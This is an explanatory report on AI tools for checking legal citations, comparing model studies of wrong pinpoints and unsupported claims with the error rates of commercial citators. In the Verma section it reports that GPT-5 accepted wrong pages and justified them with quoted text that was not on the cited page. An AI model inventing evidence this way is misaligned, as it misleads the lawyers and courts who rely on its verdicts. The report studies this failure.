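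According to Legal Tech Monitor, Filevine uses opinions from CourtListener's free collection and licenses the page numbers and reporter citations that the collection lacks. Even with page numbers, a language model checking a citation may accept a page that doesn't contain the supporting passage.

### Testing whether models read the page

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, separated the reading problem from the pagination problem by giving the models the text of the cited page or pages, or the full opinion if the citation had no pinpoint. Each model also received a paragraph from a legal document with one citation marked. It had to say whether the source supported the claim and explain why.

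The citations came from two existing collections, CLERC (court opinions) and BriefMe (briefs to the Supreme Court). Verma kept only citations to cases, 2,965 from the opinions and 641 from the briefs. A language model then selected the citations offered as direct support for a legal claim, about 70% of each set, and left out those that only gave background or traced a case's history.

Verma treated the original citations as correct and created errors at three levels of difficulty:

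- **Easy:** a citation to an unrelated case replaces the original.
- **Medium:** the replacement is another case cited elsewhere in the same document, so the subject is often similar. Only the court opinions have this level, because the briefs came without the surrounding paragraphs.
- **Hard:** the case stays the same and only the pinpoint changes.

A changed page can still support the claim by chance, so three legal analysts with litigation experience labeled a sample of citations without seeing the expected answers. On average, they agreed with Verma's labels for 88% of the court opinion citations and 84% of the brief citations. Each analyst labeled only 23 citations per collection, and one agreed with just 70% of the labels on briefs. Still, bad labels cannot explain most of the misses. If one in eight changed pages supported the claim, a perfect checker would score about 88%, and no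 model came near that on court opinions.

Verma tested 14 configurations of 13 models, running one model both with and without extended reasoning. The models range from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026. They caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases and 74% to 93% on the medium level. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

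Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, which would make a wrong page easier to spot, but did not test this. The results for briefs are also less certain because only 145 of the brief citations had a pinpoint. If about 70% of those were direct support, the hard test used roughly 100 citations, and a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight points either way.

The more expensive models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet models, but it also raised the fewest false alarms, flagging 4% of the correct citations in court opinions and 5% in briefs. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in opinions, 61%, but it also flagged 35% of the correct citations. Extended reasoning raised the share of wrong pages that GPT-5.4 caught from 49% to 60% in opinions and from 64% to 82% in briefs, and false alarms fell slightly.

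In a smaller experiment, Verma replaced the cited case with one that the original discusses only to distinguish or criticize. With the same instructions, the models caught 68% to 100% of these swaps, in sets of about 35 citations each. These results don't support Verma's suggestion that such swaps may be even harder to detect than wrong pages.

Newer models may do better. Opus 4.8, which is more recent than any model Verma tested, did poorly in the Princeton study, but on a harder task in which it had to find the page breaks itself. Neither study tested Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra, which invented almost no citations to Thai statutes.

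### How GPT-5 came to accept wrong pages

Verma examined the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted. One concerns the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which investors may be unable to claim that an optimistic forecast misled them if the same document clearly warned of the risks. A court had written that the doctrine "merely reflects the unremarkable proposition that statements must be analyzed in context". The court cited *Rubinstein v. Collins* and noted that *Rubinstein* cited page 364 of a case about the prospectus for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. Verma changed the page number from 364 to 371.

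Page 371 describes the prospectus's warnings about competition among casinos in Atlantic City and does not state the rule. GPT-5 nevertheless accepted the citation, explaining that the case "explicitly says" courts must consider "an alleged misrepresentation within the context in which it was communicated", but those words are not on the page.

Verma found three patterns in these mistakes. The first is that the model accepts a page as support for a claim because both are on the same topic. Page 371 looks relevant because it comes from the right case and concerns the right prospectus.

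The second is that the model invents evidence. In about two-thirds of the misses, GPT-5's explanation referred to text that was not on the page, often with phrases such as "expressly states". Some of this text may come from elsewhere in the opinion. When asked about page 457 of *SEC v. Chenery*, GPT-5 quoted a line about agencies not having to justify their decisions "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement". The Supreme Court did write that, and the correct page was 462. GPT-5 may have reproduced the line from its training data, since the opinion is famous, or copied it from the document it was checking. Either way, its explanation falsely assures a lawyer that the words are on the cited page.

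The third is that the model does not check quotations. Most of the wrong-page examples contained a quotation, and when GPT-5 missed one of these examples, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time.

A judge who accepted one of these citations would usually not be misled about the law, because the case does support the claim, on another page. In one exception, the changed pinpoint for *United States v. Seckinger*, a government contracts case, pointed to a dissent, which is not the law, and GPT-5 accepted that too. The larger concern is that a model that approves a page because the topic fits might also approve a case that doesn't support the claim on any page.

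### What a stricter prompt changed

Verma then rewrote the prompt, the instructions that accompany each question. In the new version, Verma told the models to check that any quoted words appear on the page, judge that page and not the case in general, and write "expressly states" only if the words or a close paraphrase were there. Verma also included an example of a page from the right case that did not support the claim.

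With the stricter prompt, every model caught more wrong pages but also flagged more correct citations. The table gives results for six of the configurations, with the original prompt before the arrow and the stricter one after it.

| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | Correct citations flagged, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | Correct citations flagged, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% → 78% | 35% → 49% | 80% → 89% | 51% → 59% |
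| GPT-5 | 56% → 69% | 12% → 17% | 77% → 91% | 14% → 23% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% → 73% | 13% → 20% | 82% → 89% | 14% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% → 52% | 4% → 5% | 54% → 77% | 5% → 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% → 78% | 12% → 36% | 75% → 91% | 12% → 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% → 68% | 11% → 14% | 83% → 89% | 12% → 19% |

Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more skeptical overall, not more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms tripled, but it is too harsh on Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages in opinions with one extra false alarm per 100 correct citations. The comparison is imperfect because the false alarm rate appears to include correct citations without a pinpoint, and the rate for pinpoints alone could differ. The effect of these rates on a whole brief depends on how many of its citations are wrong.

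The new instructions may have caused some of the false alarms. They required the models to reject a citation whenever the quoted words were not on the cited page. In the casino example, the quotation comes from *Rubinstein*, which merely cites the casino case. If the words are also missing from page 364, as they may well be, a model that followed the instruction exactly would reject the correct page.

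### What text matching would fix

A program could search for the quotation before any model reads the page, and it couldn't invent a passage to justify its answer. GPT-5 missed 44.5% of the wrong pages in court opinions. Verma does not report how many of those misses included a quotation. If half did, then at the 92% rate a search would show that the words were absent in 46% of the misses. Recall would rise from 55.5% to about 76%, compared with the 69% GPT-5 reached with the stricter prompt.

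If the program has the whole opinion with its page breaks, it can also report the correct page for a quotation. A lawyer told that the quotation is on page 1464, not 1467, can correct the brief in seconds. Without page breaks, the program can still confirm the wording, but it should report the page as unchecked.

The number of false alarms would depend mostly on whether the program matched each quotation to the right source. In the casino example, it would have to distinguish "citing" from "quoting" and search *Rubinstein* instead. Fixed rules can handle the usual forms, and a language model could help with unusual sentences, as long as the program itself then searched for the exact words. Verma did not test such a system, so the 76% estimate does not measure how many correct citations it would flag.

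Matching exact words cannot help when the brief paraphrases the case, so the model has to decide whether the page supports the claim. On wrong-page examples, the stricter prompt raised GPT-5's recall by 14.1 points for those with a quotation and 10.5 points for those without one.

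## Whether the source supports the claim

To check a paraphrase, a program has to compare the meaning of a sentence in the brief with that of an opinion that may run to dozens of pages. Software is fairly good at detecting when the two conflict, but worse at detecting when the opinion never addresses the point, which is a common problem with citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), only a few of the cases cited in a lawyer's AI-drafted briefs did not exist, but the California Court of Appeal wrote that many "do not discuss the topics for which they are cited".

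### What counts as support

A source supports a proposition if the cited text is enough to establish it as the brief words it. If the text establishes the opposite, it contradicts the proposition. If it does neither, support is absent, even when the text is on the same subject. *Gilberto Lopez Mendoza*, a workers' compensation decision from the California Department of Industrial Relations, contains a typical example. One side cited a real case, *Reynolds*, on whether an employee's belief that a coworker was a supervisor can pause the deadline for a claim. The judge looked it up and found that *Reynolds* concerns the deadline but has nothing to do with a coworker's status.

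Some citations aren't meant to support a claim, so Verma left out those that only give background or history. Others point to contrary authority, which lawyers often mark with a signal such as "but see". A checker that ignored the signal would flag an honest citation of a contrary case as an error.

When a citation does offer support for a rule of law, it matters whose view the passage expresses. Judge Yegan's short opinion in *Watson v. State of California* (1993) shows most of the possibilities. James Watson hurt his leg playing basketball in a county jail. Medical staff at the jail and two state prisons saw him several times but did not treat what turned out to be a ruptured Achilles tendon. He sued California under a statute on prisoners' medical care and lost.

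| Kind of passage | Example from *Watson* | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Holding, a ruling needed to decide the case | The statute does not make the state liable when prison doctors misdiagnose a prisoner | A statement of California law |
| Passing remark | Prison guards need not be better at diagnosis than doctors | Probably not a firm rule, since no guard's judgment was in dispute |
| Party's argument | The duty to summon care includes a duty to provide reasonable care | Only the statement that Watson argued this, because the court rejected it |
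| Recital of facts | Watson walked into the prison clinic | A statement about what happened in this case |

*Watson* has no dissent. A dissent is a separate opinion by a judge who disagrees with the result, and it can support only a statement about that judge's view.

A quotation check can miss these differences. A brief could quote *Watson* as stating that California "had reason to know that appellant's medical condition required surgery". Those words are in the opinion, but the sentence opens with "We reject the argument". Ryan Anderson, Filevine's chief executive, told Legal Tech Monitor that false support often comes from a dissent or a summary of a case's history.

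Lawyers also cite cases that resemble their client's situation but don't state the rule they want. Watson relied on *Zeilman v. County of Kern*, in which a woman on crutches fell in a county jail. An appeals court had ruled that a jury should decide whether her condition ought to have alerted the staff. The case directly supports the proposition that a prisoner's visible condition can put a county on notice, but it supported Watson's claim only by analogy. Yegan rejected the analogy because Watson's injury was much less obvious and staff had treated him whenever he asked.

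Citing *Zeilman* was not an error, though, and a checker should not treat a weak analogy like a false statement. Filevine describes a similar problem in *Sherwood v. County of Botetourt*, where a party accurately quoted two cases whose facts differed from its own. Filevine says its LOIS system did not label the citations as hallucinations and left the lawyer to judge whether the cases helped. That seems right, provided the tool makes clear that it has not confirmed that the cases directly support the claim.

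### Two flagged citations

Anderson demonstrated LOIS on briefs from cases in which courts had already found problems. One brief asserted that the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court had "squarely held" that "100% healed" policies violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. Under such a policy, an employee can return to work only after a full recovery. LOIS reported that "100% healed" appeared in the opinion only in the plaintiff's request to return to full duty.

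If that report is accurate, the citation does not support the brief's claim of an especially clear ruling, because an employee's request is not a ruling. A search for the phrase would have found it and might have made the citation look sound. A court can also condemn a policy without using its nickname, so even when the phrase is missing, the checker has to look for the rule in other words.

The second citation is to *Watson*, which a brief cited to support the claim that section 845.6 of California's Government Code imposes an affirmative duty to summon medical care for prisoners. Filevine argues that the court held the opposite, because it found that the statute confers broad immunity and ruled against Watson.

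California's *Government Code section 845.6* grants immunity for failing to obtain medical care for a prisoner, but it makes a public employer liable if an employee knows, or has reason to know, that a prisoner needs immediate care and does not take reasonable action to summon it. Yegan mentioned both the "broad general immunity" and "a statutory duty to summon medical care" on the same page. Watson lost because staff had seen him each time he asked, and the duty to summon care does not cover the quality of the care.

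The brief therefore overstated the law if it left out the limits on the duty, but it did not state the opposite of the law. "Supported only in part" would be a better verdict than "inverted". The flag was still useful because it would send a lawyer back to a page that clearly states the limits.

Watson's loss is weak evidence about the rule, because courts often state a rule and then find that the facts don't meet it. The same caution applies to another of Anderson's examples, a brief that cited *Knight v. Baptist Hospital of Miami* for the proposition that punishing similar employees differently is evidence of discrimination disguised by a pretext. LOIS reported that the quoted sentence was not in the opinion and that the court's reasoning contradicted the proposition, because the court found that the other employee was not similar enough. The missing quotation is a serious defect, but the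 finding about the other employee is consistent with the rule.

### Scoring similarity

Clearbrief, an add-in for Microsoft Word, scores how well each sentence of a brief matches its source. According to the ABA Journal, the lawyer uploads the case documents, and the program color-codes each sentence by how well supported it seems. LawNext reports that Clearbrief has patented the score and that a low score means the source may not support the sentence.

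LawNext does not give the formula, but programs usually calculate such scores with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, produced by a model trained to give similar lists to similar texts. The program compares the sentence's embedding with that of each passage in the source, keeps the highest score and flags the sentence if that score is below a set threshold.

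The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

> similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the lists, and dividing by it makes the similarity depend only on direction. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

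The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) explains that this method assumes faithful text is similar to its source. The method is therefore good at exposing a citation to an unrelated case. But a false statement can also be similar to the source. As with edit distance, adding one "not" may hardly change the score. Similarity also does not show whether a matching passage is a holding or an argument that the court rejected, so the employee's request in the "100% healed" case could score high.

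Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured the problem outside law. Similarity methods caught 94% of artificial errors with no false alarms. On three collections of real errors made by language models, embedding methods calibrated the same way wrongly flagged 50%, 88% and 100% of the correct answers. The real errors were so similar to their sources that a threshold strict enough to catch them also flagged much of the correct text.

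*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines similarity with a comparison of numbers, dividing the count of numbers that appear in both texts by the count that appear in either. If a brief gives a deadline of 30 days and the source gives 60, the result is 0/2, or zero, however similar the sentences are. This would catch many wrong dates and amounts, but it would not catch a missing "unless".

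Clearbrief advertises that it checks citations without generative AI, "so it can't hallucinate". This is an advantage over a model that invents a passage to justify its verdict. But a repeatable score can still be wrong, so the company's promise of "100% certainty" for its citation tools cannot extend to whether a case supports a point. *Clearbrief Review* (McMullan, Rapoport and Askeroth, 2025) recommended the product to Nevada lawyers with minor reservations, including that highly nuanced legal arguments may need more checking.

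### Classifying the claim

A classifier treats the source as true and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not found. Researchers call this task natural language inference. A similarity score is a single number, so it does not distinguish a source that contradicts the claim from one that never mentions it.

The labels call for different responses. If the opinion contradicts the claim, the lawyer probably has to change the argument. If the opinion doesn't contain the claim, the claim may still be correct, and another case may support it. Some tests leave out this distinction. *CaseFacts* (2026), for example, makes its refuted claims by negating true statements about Supreme Court decisions, which tests for contradiction but not for missing support.

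Even with three labels, none fits *Watson* well, because the duty exists but is narrower than the brief suggested. The lawyer also can't see from the label which passage it was based on.

### Asking for a reasoned verdict

A language model can instead receive the source with the relevant part of the brief and explain whether the source supports it. LOIS presents its results in this style, with a chart that shows each citation, the proposition it is cited for, what the system found in the opinion and a status, such as "verified", "ambiguous" or "mischaracterized".

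This method is the best suited of the three to the problems in *Watson*. A model can identify when a sentence reports a party's argument, explain that a duty has limits or describe a citation as an analogy. It can also give made-up reasons, as GPT-5 often did when it accepted wrong pages in Verma's test. Verma suggests splitting the task into finding the relevant passage and then judging whether it supports the claim. If the checker has to copy the passage exactly, a simple search can confirm that it appears in the source before anyone relies on the verdict.

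A status label should also make clear what the tool checked. Filevine warns that with a poor prompt, LOIS may label a citation "verified" because the case exists, while telling the user to confirm the parenthetical that summarizes it. A lawyer who reads only the label would think the tool had checked the summary.

Liu and colleagues tested agents on misrepresented cases, and GPT-5 caught 83.2% of them. Some of the misrepresentations were real sentences that the researchers had altered. In one original sentence, "these rules" could not support a claim for retaliatory firing, and the researchers broadened this to any private policies under Kansas law. Other misrepresentations came from an earlier study in which language models had tried to state the main holding of a case. The Princeton group checked 300 of those attempts by hand and found 42 correct.

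### What PARCEL tested

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, built PARCEL, a larger test of the classification method. It uses explanatory parentheticals, the short summaries that lawyers put after a citation. For example, *Watson* cites a case about a prisoner with a bad headache and notes in a parenthetical that the court found no liability.

The researchers collected 85 briefs filed in New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, and had Gemini 3 Flash extract more than 700 parentheticals. They removed direct quotations and simple factual summaries and used the remaining 180 as examples of style. A model then read 85 of the court's decisions from 2024 and 2025 and wrote up to ten supported claims about each, 849 in all.

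Next, a model turned these into false claims while reading the full decision, so that the vocabulary and topic still fit. To create contradictions, it:

- swapped one name or statute for another from the same opinion
- reversed the outcome, such as changing "affirmed" to "reversed"
- changed a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of"
- attributed the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse.

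To create claims with no support, it added a precedent that the decision does not cite, a plausible detail that the decision does not contain, or a statement that the court had declined to address an argument nobody discussed. The finished set has 3,396 claims. About a quarter are supported, half are contradicted and a quarter are not found.

Seven models received the full decision and one claim at a time, with only brief instructions. Their accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, however, and the dangerous mistake is to accept a claim that the source does not support. Demir and Canbaz therefore also report the false entailment rate, or FER:

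> FER = P(ŷ = 1 | y ∈ {−1, 0})

Here *y* is the correct label and *ŷ* is the model's answer, with 1 for supported, −1 for contradicted and 0 for not found. The FER is the share of unsupported claims that the model marks as supported. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an FER of 9.98%, so it accepted about 254 of the 2,547 unsupported claims. If a checker flags every claim that the model doesn't mark as supported, its recall is 1 minus the FER, or about 90% here.

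| Model | Accuracy | Contradicted claims accepted | Not-found claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.97 | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.95 | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.94 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.93 | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.90 | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 4.4% | 48.8% |

On average, the models accepted 15.4% of the claims with no support but only 4.3% of the contradicted ones. Llama accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the averages are about 9.9% and 4.3%, so the other models still accepted claims with no support more than twice as often as contradicted ones.

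Unsupported claims are harder to detect than contradicted ones, probably because a single sentence in the opinion can reveal a contradiction, while a model has to consider the whole opinion to establish that support is missing. *JuryProbe* (2026) found a similar weakness outside law. Models given the reference text accepted all 300 correct claims, but they also accepted 42 of 300 claims with false additions that the reference neither confirmed nor contradicted.

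Accuracy also depended on the kind of false claim. Models correctly labeled 97% of the claims with a changed condition but 86% of those that confused a majority with a dissent. They did worst on added precedents, averaging 72%, with Llama at 24% and Gemini 3 Flash at 95%. These figures slightly understate how well the models would work as checkers, because a model that mislabels an absent precedent as "contradicted" still warns the lawyer.

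### When the model knows the law

Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong. A recurring cause of the errors was that a claim was legally correct but missing from the decision. One claim described an appeal from a conviction "involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision mentions only a violation of Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600(2)(a). Most of the models marked the claim as supported, evidently using information about that section that was not in the decision.

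The researchers count this as an error because the description is not in the text the models received. Many lawyers would disagree, since the parenthetical is accurate and anyone can look up the statute. The description does little harm here, but it shows that the models used legal knowledge from training to fill a gap in the source. They could do the same when that knowledge is out of date or when the court said nothing on the point.

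Another legal test rewards models for using knowledge from outside the supplied text, which PARCEL penalizes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a question from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, that asks whether a taxpayer named Alice with a taxable income of $97,407 owes $24,056 under a section of the tax code. The correct answer in the key is yes, which matches the full statute, under which she owes $17,544 plus 31% of her income above $76,400. But the text in the prompt omits the tax rates, so a model that relied strictly on that text would get the question wrong, while one that knew the rates from training would get it right.

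A citation checker should have a separate label for claims that are correct but that the cited decision does not explain. That label would help a lawyer more than "supported" or "not found", and the lawyer could fix the problem by citing the statute as well.

### Why the scores are higher than for wrong pages

PARCEL's results look far better than Verma's for wrong pages, mainly for reasons other than the models used. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was tested on both, flagged 90% of PARCEL's unsupported claims with almost no false alarms. It caught only 59% of Verma's wrong pages in court opinions and flagged 12% of the correct citations.

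One difference is that a claim passes in PARCEL if the support is anywhere in the opinion. Most of Verma's wrong-page citations would pass that test, because only the page was wrong. Verma's wrong pages also lack support rather than contradict the claim, whereas two-thirds of PARCEL's unsupported claims are contradictions. PARCEL's models did worse when support was absent.

PARCEL's claims are also easier to interpret, because each is a single short statement that a model wrote from the decision itself. Verma used real paragraphs, so the checker first had to work out which claim belonged to the marked citation. That step is itself difficult. When Verma asked a model to alter only the claim attached to one citation, the model often changed text that belonged to other citations.

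The labels are uncertain in both tests. The analysts who checked a sample of Verma's labels disagreed with some of them. Demir and Canbaz labeled each claim according to how they had constructed it and report no similar check. Gemini 3 Flash, which scored best, may have had an advantage because it extracted the parentheticals that served as models for the claims.

A checker that reads whole opinions may therefore do better than Verma's figures suggest, but PARCEL's figures are probably too optimistic for real briefs. Sinha's results are another reason for caution, because they were excellent on artificial errors but poor on real ones.

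### Checking facts against the record

Briefs also make claims about what happened, which lawyers support by citing the contracts, emails, medical charts and transcripts in the record. A citation such as "Leme Dep. at 246" refers to page 246 of a deposition, an interview under oath before trial. Clearbrief scores sentences about facts with the same method it uses for sentences about law. It can also suggest other places in the record that might support a sentence, a function the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2021) described.

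No public database contains most of these documents, so the tool can check only what the lawyer gives it. A "not found" result may mean that someone forgot to upload an exhibit. But the lawyer has the complete collection, and a checker doesn't need a Westlaw subscription to read it.

Transcripts are hard to check because the words that match a claim may come from the lawyer asking the questions. In *Leme v. Southern Baptist Hospital Florida* (2017), a lawyer asked the witness whether she just put down what her doctors had said, regardless of what she knew she could see. She answered "No" and explained that she had difficulty with contrast. A brief that attributed the lawyer's suggestion to her would be wrong, even though it would closely match the transcript's wording. A checker has to read the question and answer together, because her "No" can't be understood without the question.

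Witnesses can also change their testimony. Watson said in his deposition that he saw medical staff every time he asked to at both prisons. He later added, in a correction, that he had "received no meaningful medical attention". A citation to the original page would be accurate but incomplete, and a checker could not detect this without the correction.

Different parts of the record can conflict as well. In the claim form he filed with the government, Watson stated that both prisons had refused to treat him, which is hard to reconcile with his deposition. A tool that searches for the best support for a sentence could find the claim form and stop there. For a disputed fact, it should also search for evidence against the sentence.

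A court's holding is itself a source of law, so an accurate account of it tells the reader what that court decided. Testimony is only evidence, and it can be wrong even when it is reported accurately. One of Watson's doctors testified that a patient with a torn Achilles tendon would be screaming in pain and would need crutches or a wheelchair. But Watson had walked into the clinic, and another doctor later found that his tendon had ruptured. The transcript supports the claim "the doctor testified that a patient would need crutches", but not the claim "a patient would need crutches".

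## Whether the case is still good law

In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* that judges should accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. An argument that relies on *Chevron* for the old rule will now fail, even if the brief names the case correctly, quotes it exactly and gives the right page. As Vaquill points out, CourtListener shows which opinions cite which, but has no note that *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*. To learn that, a lawyer has to read the later opinions or use a citator, which tracks them.

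### How a decision loses its force

A decision can lose its force on appeal, or years later in a case between different parties. Citators list what happens on appeal as the case's direct history.

| Event | What happens | What is left to cite |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | A higher court changes the result of the same case | Any rulings that the higher court did not disturb |
| Vacatur | A court cancels the decision, often so that the judge below can start again | Nothing binding, though the reasoning may still persuade |
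| Overruling | A court rejects the rule in a later case | The result for the original parties, but not the rule |
| Supersession | A legislature rewrites the statute that the court interpreted | An account of what the law used to be |
| Limitation | A later court keeps the rule but narrows it | The rule, in fewer situations |

Supersession is easy to miss because no court has to act. The Supreme Court set a strict deadline for pay discrimination claims in *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* in 2007, and Congress changed the law in 2009. A citator that covers only court opinions would not reflect the change until a later opinion mentioned it.

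Most negative treatment is much milder than this. Typically, a later court "distinguishes" a case, meaning it finds the facts too different for the rule to apply. The earlier case remains good law, although a lawyer citing it may need to explain why the client's facts are closer to that case's than to the later case's.

A court can also overrule one part of a decision and leave another in force. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*'s rule on agencies but wrote that it was not calling into question the earlier cases that had relied on that rule, including *Chevron*'s own ruling on the Clean Air Act. The statement "*Chevron* is bad law" is therefore true only of the rule on agencies.

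### One signal for a whole opinion

Frank Shepard, a publishing salesman, created the first citator in the 1870s, according to LexisNexis, which now owns Shepard's. Westlaw introduced a rival, KeyCite, in the 1990s. Both services link each new opinion to the cases it cites. Legal editors then analyze how the opinion treats each case and choose a label, such as "distinguished by" or "overruled by". The service condenses a case's labels into a colored signal next to its name. A red signal means that the case is no longer good law on at least one point, and a yellow one means that a later court has treated it negatively.

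A signal for a whole opinion cannot show which ruling in it has been overruled. A red signal on *Chevron* would be correct for its ruling on deference to agencies, but it could lead a lawyer to discard the ruling on the Clean Air Act, which is still sound authority. Lawyers may cite such a case if they disclose what happened to it, usually with a phrase such as "overruled on other grounds". A signal that indicates approval can also mislead, because the courts that followed the case may have followed it on a different point from the one the lawyer is citing.

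The remedy is to open the report behind the signal. According to Jenkins Law Library's guide, KeyCite, for example, has separate tabs for a case's negative treatment, its history and the references that cite it. A program that copies only the signal's color into its own report leaves out those details.

### How often the established services fail

Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published the main independent test of the older services in 2018. It covers Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite. Hellyer collected 357 citing relationships that at least one of the three had labeled negative. Each relationship pairs an earlier case with one later opinion that cites it. He then assessed the opinions to decide which labels were right.

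All three services reported negative treatment in only 53 of the 357 relationships, or 15%. They agreed on the kind of negative treatment in about 11%, according to LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?*, a review of the study. Some of the disagreement comes from services that flagged harmless citations, so Hellyer also calculated how often each service failed. A service could fail by omitting a negative treatment, marking it as positive or neutral, or labeling it negative but describing it wrongly. Legal Tech Monitor gives the failure rates as 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite.

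The most troubling errors involved four cases that the US Supreme Court had overruled. Each of the three services mislabeled at least one of them, and one service described three of the four as something other than overruled. A wrong label on one relationship also led to wrong labels on others.

Hellyer's sample included only relationships that at least one of the three services had labeled negative, so it left out any negative treatment that all three missed. The share of negative treatment that a service misses could therefore be higher than the study suggests.

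But the risk that a lawyer will unknowingly rely on an overruled case is probably much lower than 33%. Several later opinions may report the same overruling, and one correct label is enough to turn the signal red. If a service failed on a third of relationships at random, it would miss an overruling reported in three opinions about 4% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because one error can lead to others.

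Many of the failures would also have done little harm. Researchers who later reused 239 of the relationships found that a court had only distinguished the earlier case in 132 of them and had invalidated it in 30, for example by overruling or reversing it. The relationships that the services left out involved unpublished opinions, which may matter less to lawyers. Hellyer's rates are best read as the chance, as of 2018, that a service gets a single negative treatment wrong.

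Other comparisons found that the services produce different lists. Susan Nevelow Mart, then a law library director at the University of Colorado, reported in 2013 that Westlaw's and Lexis's citators shared only about a third of their relevant results. John Rizner, who led the development of Filevine's citator, recently looked up one case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*. In reported opinions, Westlaw listed 28 negative treatments and Lexis listed 13. Rizner put the overlap at about 41%.

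Rizner concluded that a firm with only one of the services might miss opinions. But his percentage fits 12 shared opinions out of 29, which would mean that Lexis found only one that Westlaw lacked. The example is weak evidence of which service is better, because a competitor chose the case and a list may be longer only because it includes milder remarks.

### What LexisNexis counted in 2026

LexisNexis published its own comparison, *Shepard's Signal vs. Westlaw KeyCite*, in July 2026. Its researchers searched Westlaw for "admissibility of evidence" in cases from 2004 to 2024. They recorded the signal each service showed for the first 1,000 cases that both had.

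| Signal | KeyCite | Shepard's |
|---|---|---|
| Red (no longer good law) | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Orange (validity questioned) | – | 0.8% |
| Yellow (some or possible negative treatment) | 20.3% | 23.2% |
| Green (positive treatment) | – | 24.5% |
| Blue (significant analysis) | – | 47.6% |
| No signal | 77.3% | 1.3% |

The company emphasizes that Shepard's gave 98.7% of the cases a signal while KeyCite left 77.3% without one. Green and blue signals account for nearly all of that gap, and while they may help a lawyer choose between sound cases, they do not warn about bad ones. The study counts signals but does not test whether they are correct.

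KeyCite marked 24 cases red and Shepard's marked 26, but LexisNexis does not report whether they were the same cases, so the similar totals don't show that the services agreed. In Hellyer's study, the services often disagreed about individual cases even though their overall failure rates were similar.

Shepard's gave a red, orange or yellow signal to 266 cases and KeyCite flagged 227, so at least 39 cases had a warning from Shepard's and none from KeyCite. Someone would have to read the later opinions to find out whether KeyCite missed problems or Shepard's gave unnecessary warnings.

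### Having a model read the later opinions

Paying editors to read court decisions is expensive because American courts issue thousands a day. Language models could read them for much less, which is why the Free Law Project is building a free citator. But the relevant text is hard to find. According to Stanford RegLab, fewer than 1% of cases overrule another case, and the overruling usually takes up a single sentence. Searching for "overrule" is not enough, because judges also overrule objections, and dissenting judges accuse their colleagues of overruling cases.

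*Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes the project's first design. The Eyecite program finds every mention of the earlier case, including short forms such as "the *Miranda* case". The system then sends a model the six sentences before and after each mention and notes whether they come from the main opinion, a concurrence or a dissent. The model has to reason in steps, repeat the case names to avoid confusing them, and rate its confidence.

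For the first test, the developers used about 1,000 Supreme Court opinions. The Court had later overruled 149 of them, which came from a list on Congress.gov, and the rest were chosen at random from opinions it had not overruled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to find over 90% of the overrulings with an F1 score above 80%. Only Mistral Large had a precision above 80%. Those models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

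The results also look better than they would in daily use, because overrulings were unusually common in the test. A model with 90% recall and an F1 score of 80% has a precision of 72%, so in this test it would wrongly flag 5% or 6% of the records that weren't overrulings. If only one record in 100 were an overruling, the same model would produce over 500 false alarms for every 90 overrulings it found. A working citator needs a far lower false positive rate or people who review the flags.

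The Free Law Project recruited volunteer librarians, lawyers and court clerks so that it could test the citator on more than overrulings. At least two people review each citation, and a third decides if they disagree. Gao (2025) reports in *Citator Expert Annotation Project* that by September 2025, 30 volunteers were reading cases and close to 4,000 citations from nearly 100 Supreme Court cases had final labels. Work on other courts had barely begun, and nearly 300 citations from ten state court cases had received a first reading.

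The labels cover only negative treatment and include "Ambiguous" for citations the experts could not agree on. The citator can return "Unverifiable" when the model is unsure or lacks solid evidence, which is safer than forcing it to choose. The project was still testing the citator in November 2026, when Hicks advised readers to use a commercial one until the project's was ready.

### How well models label negative treatment

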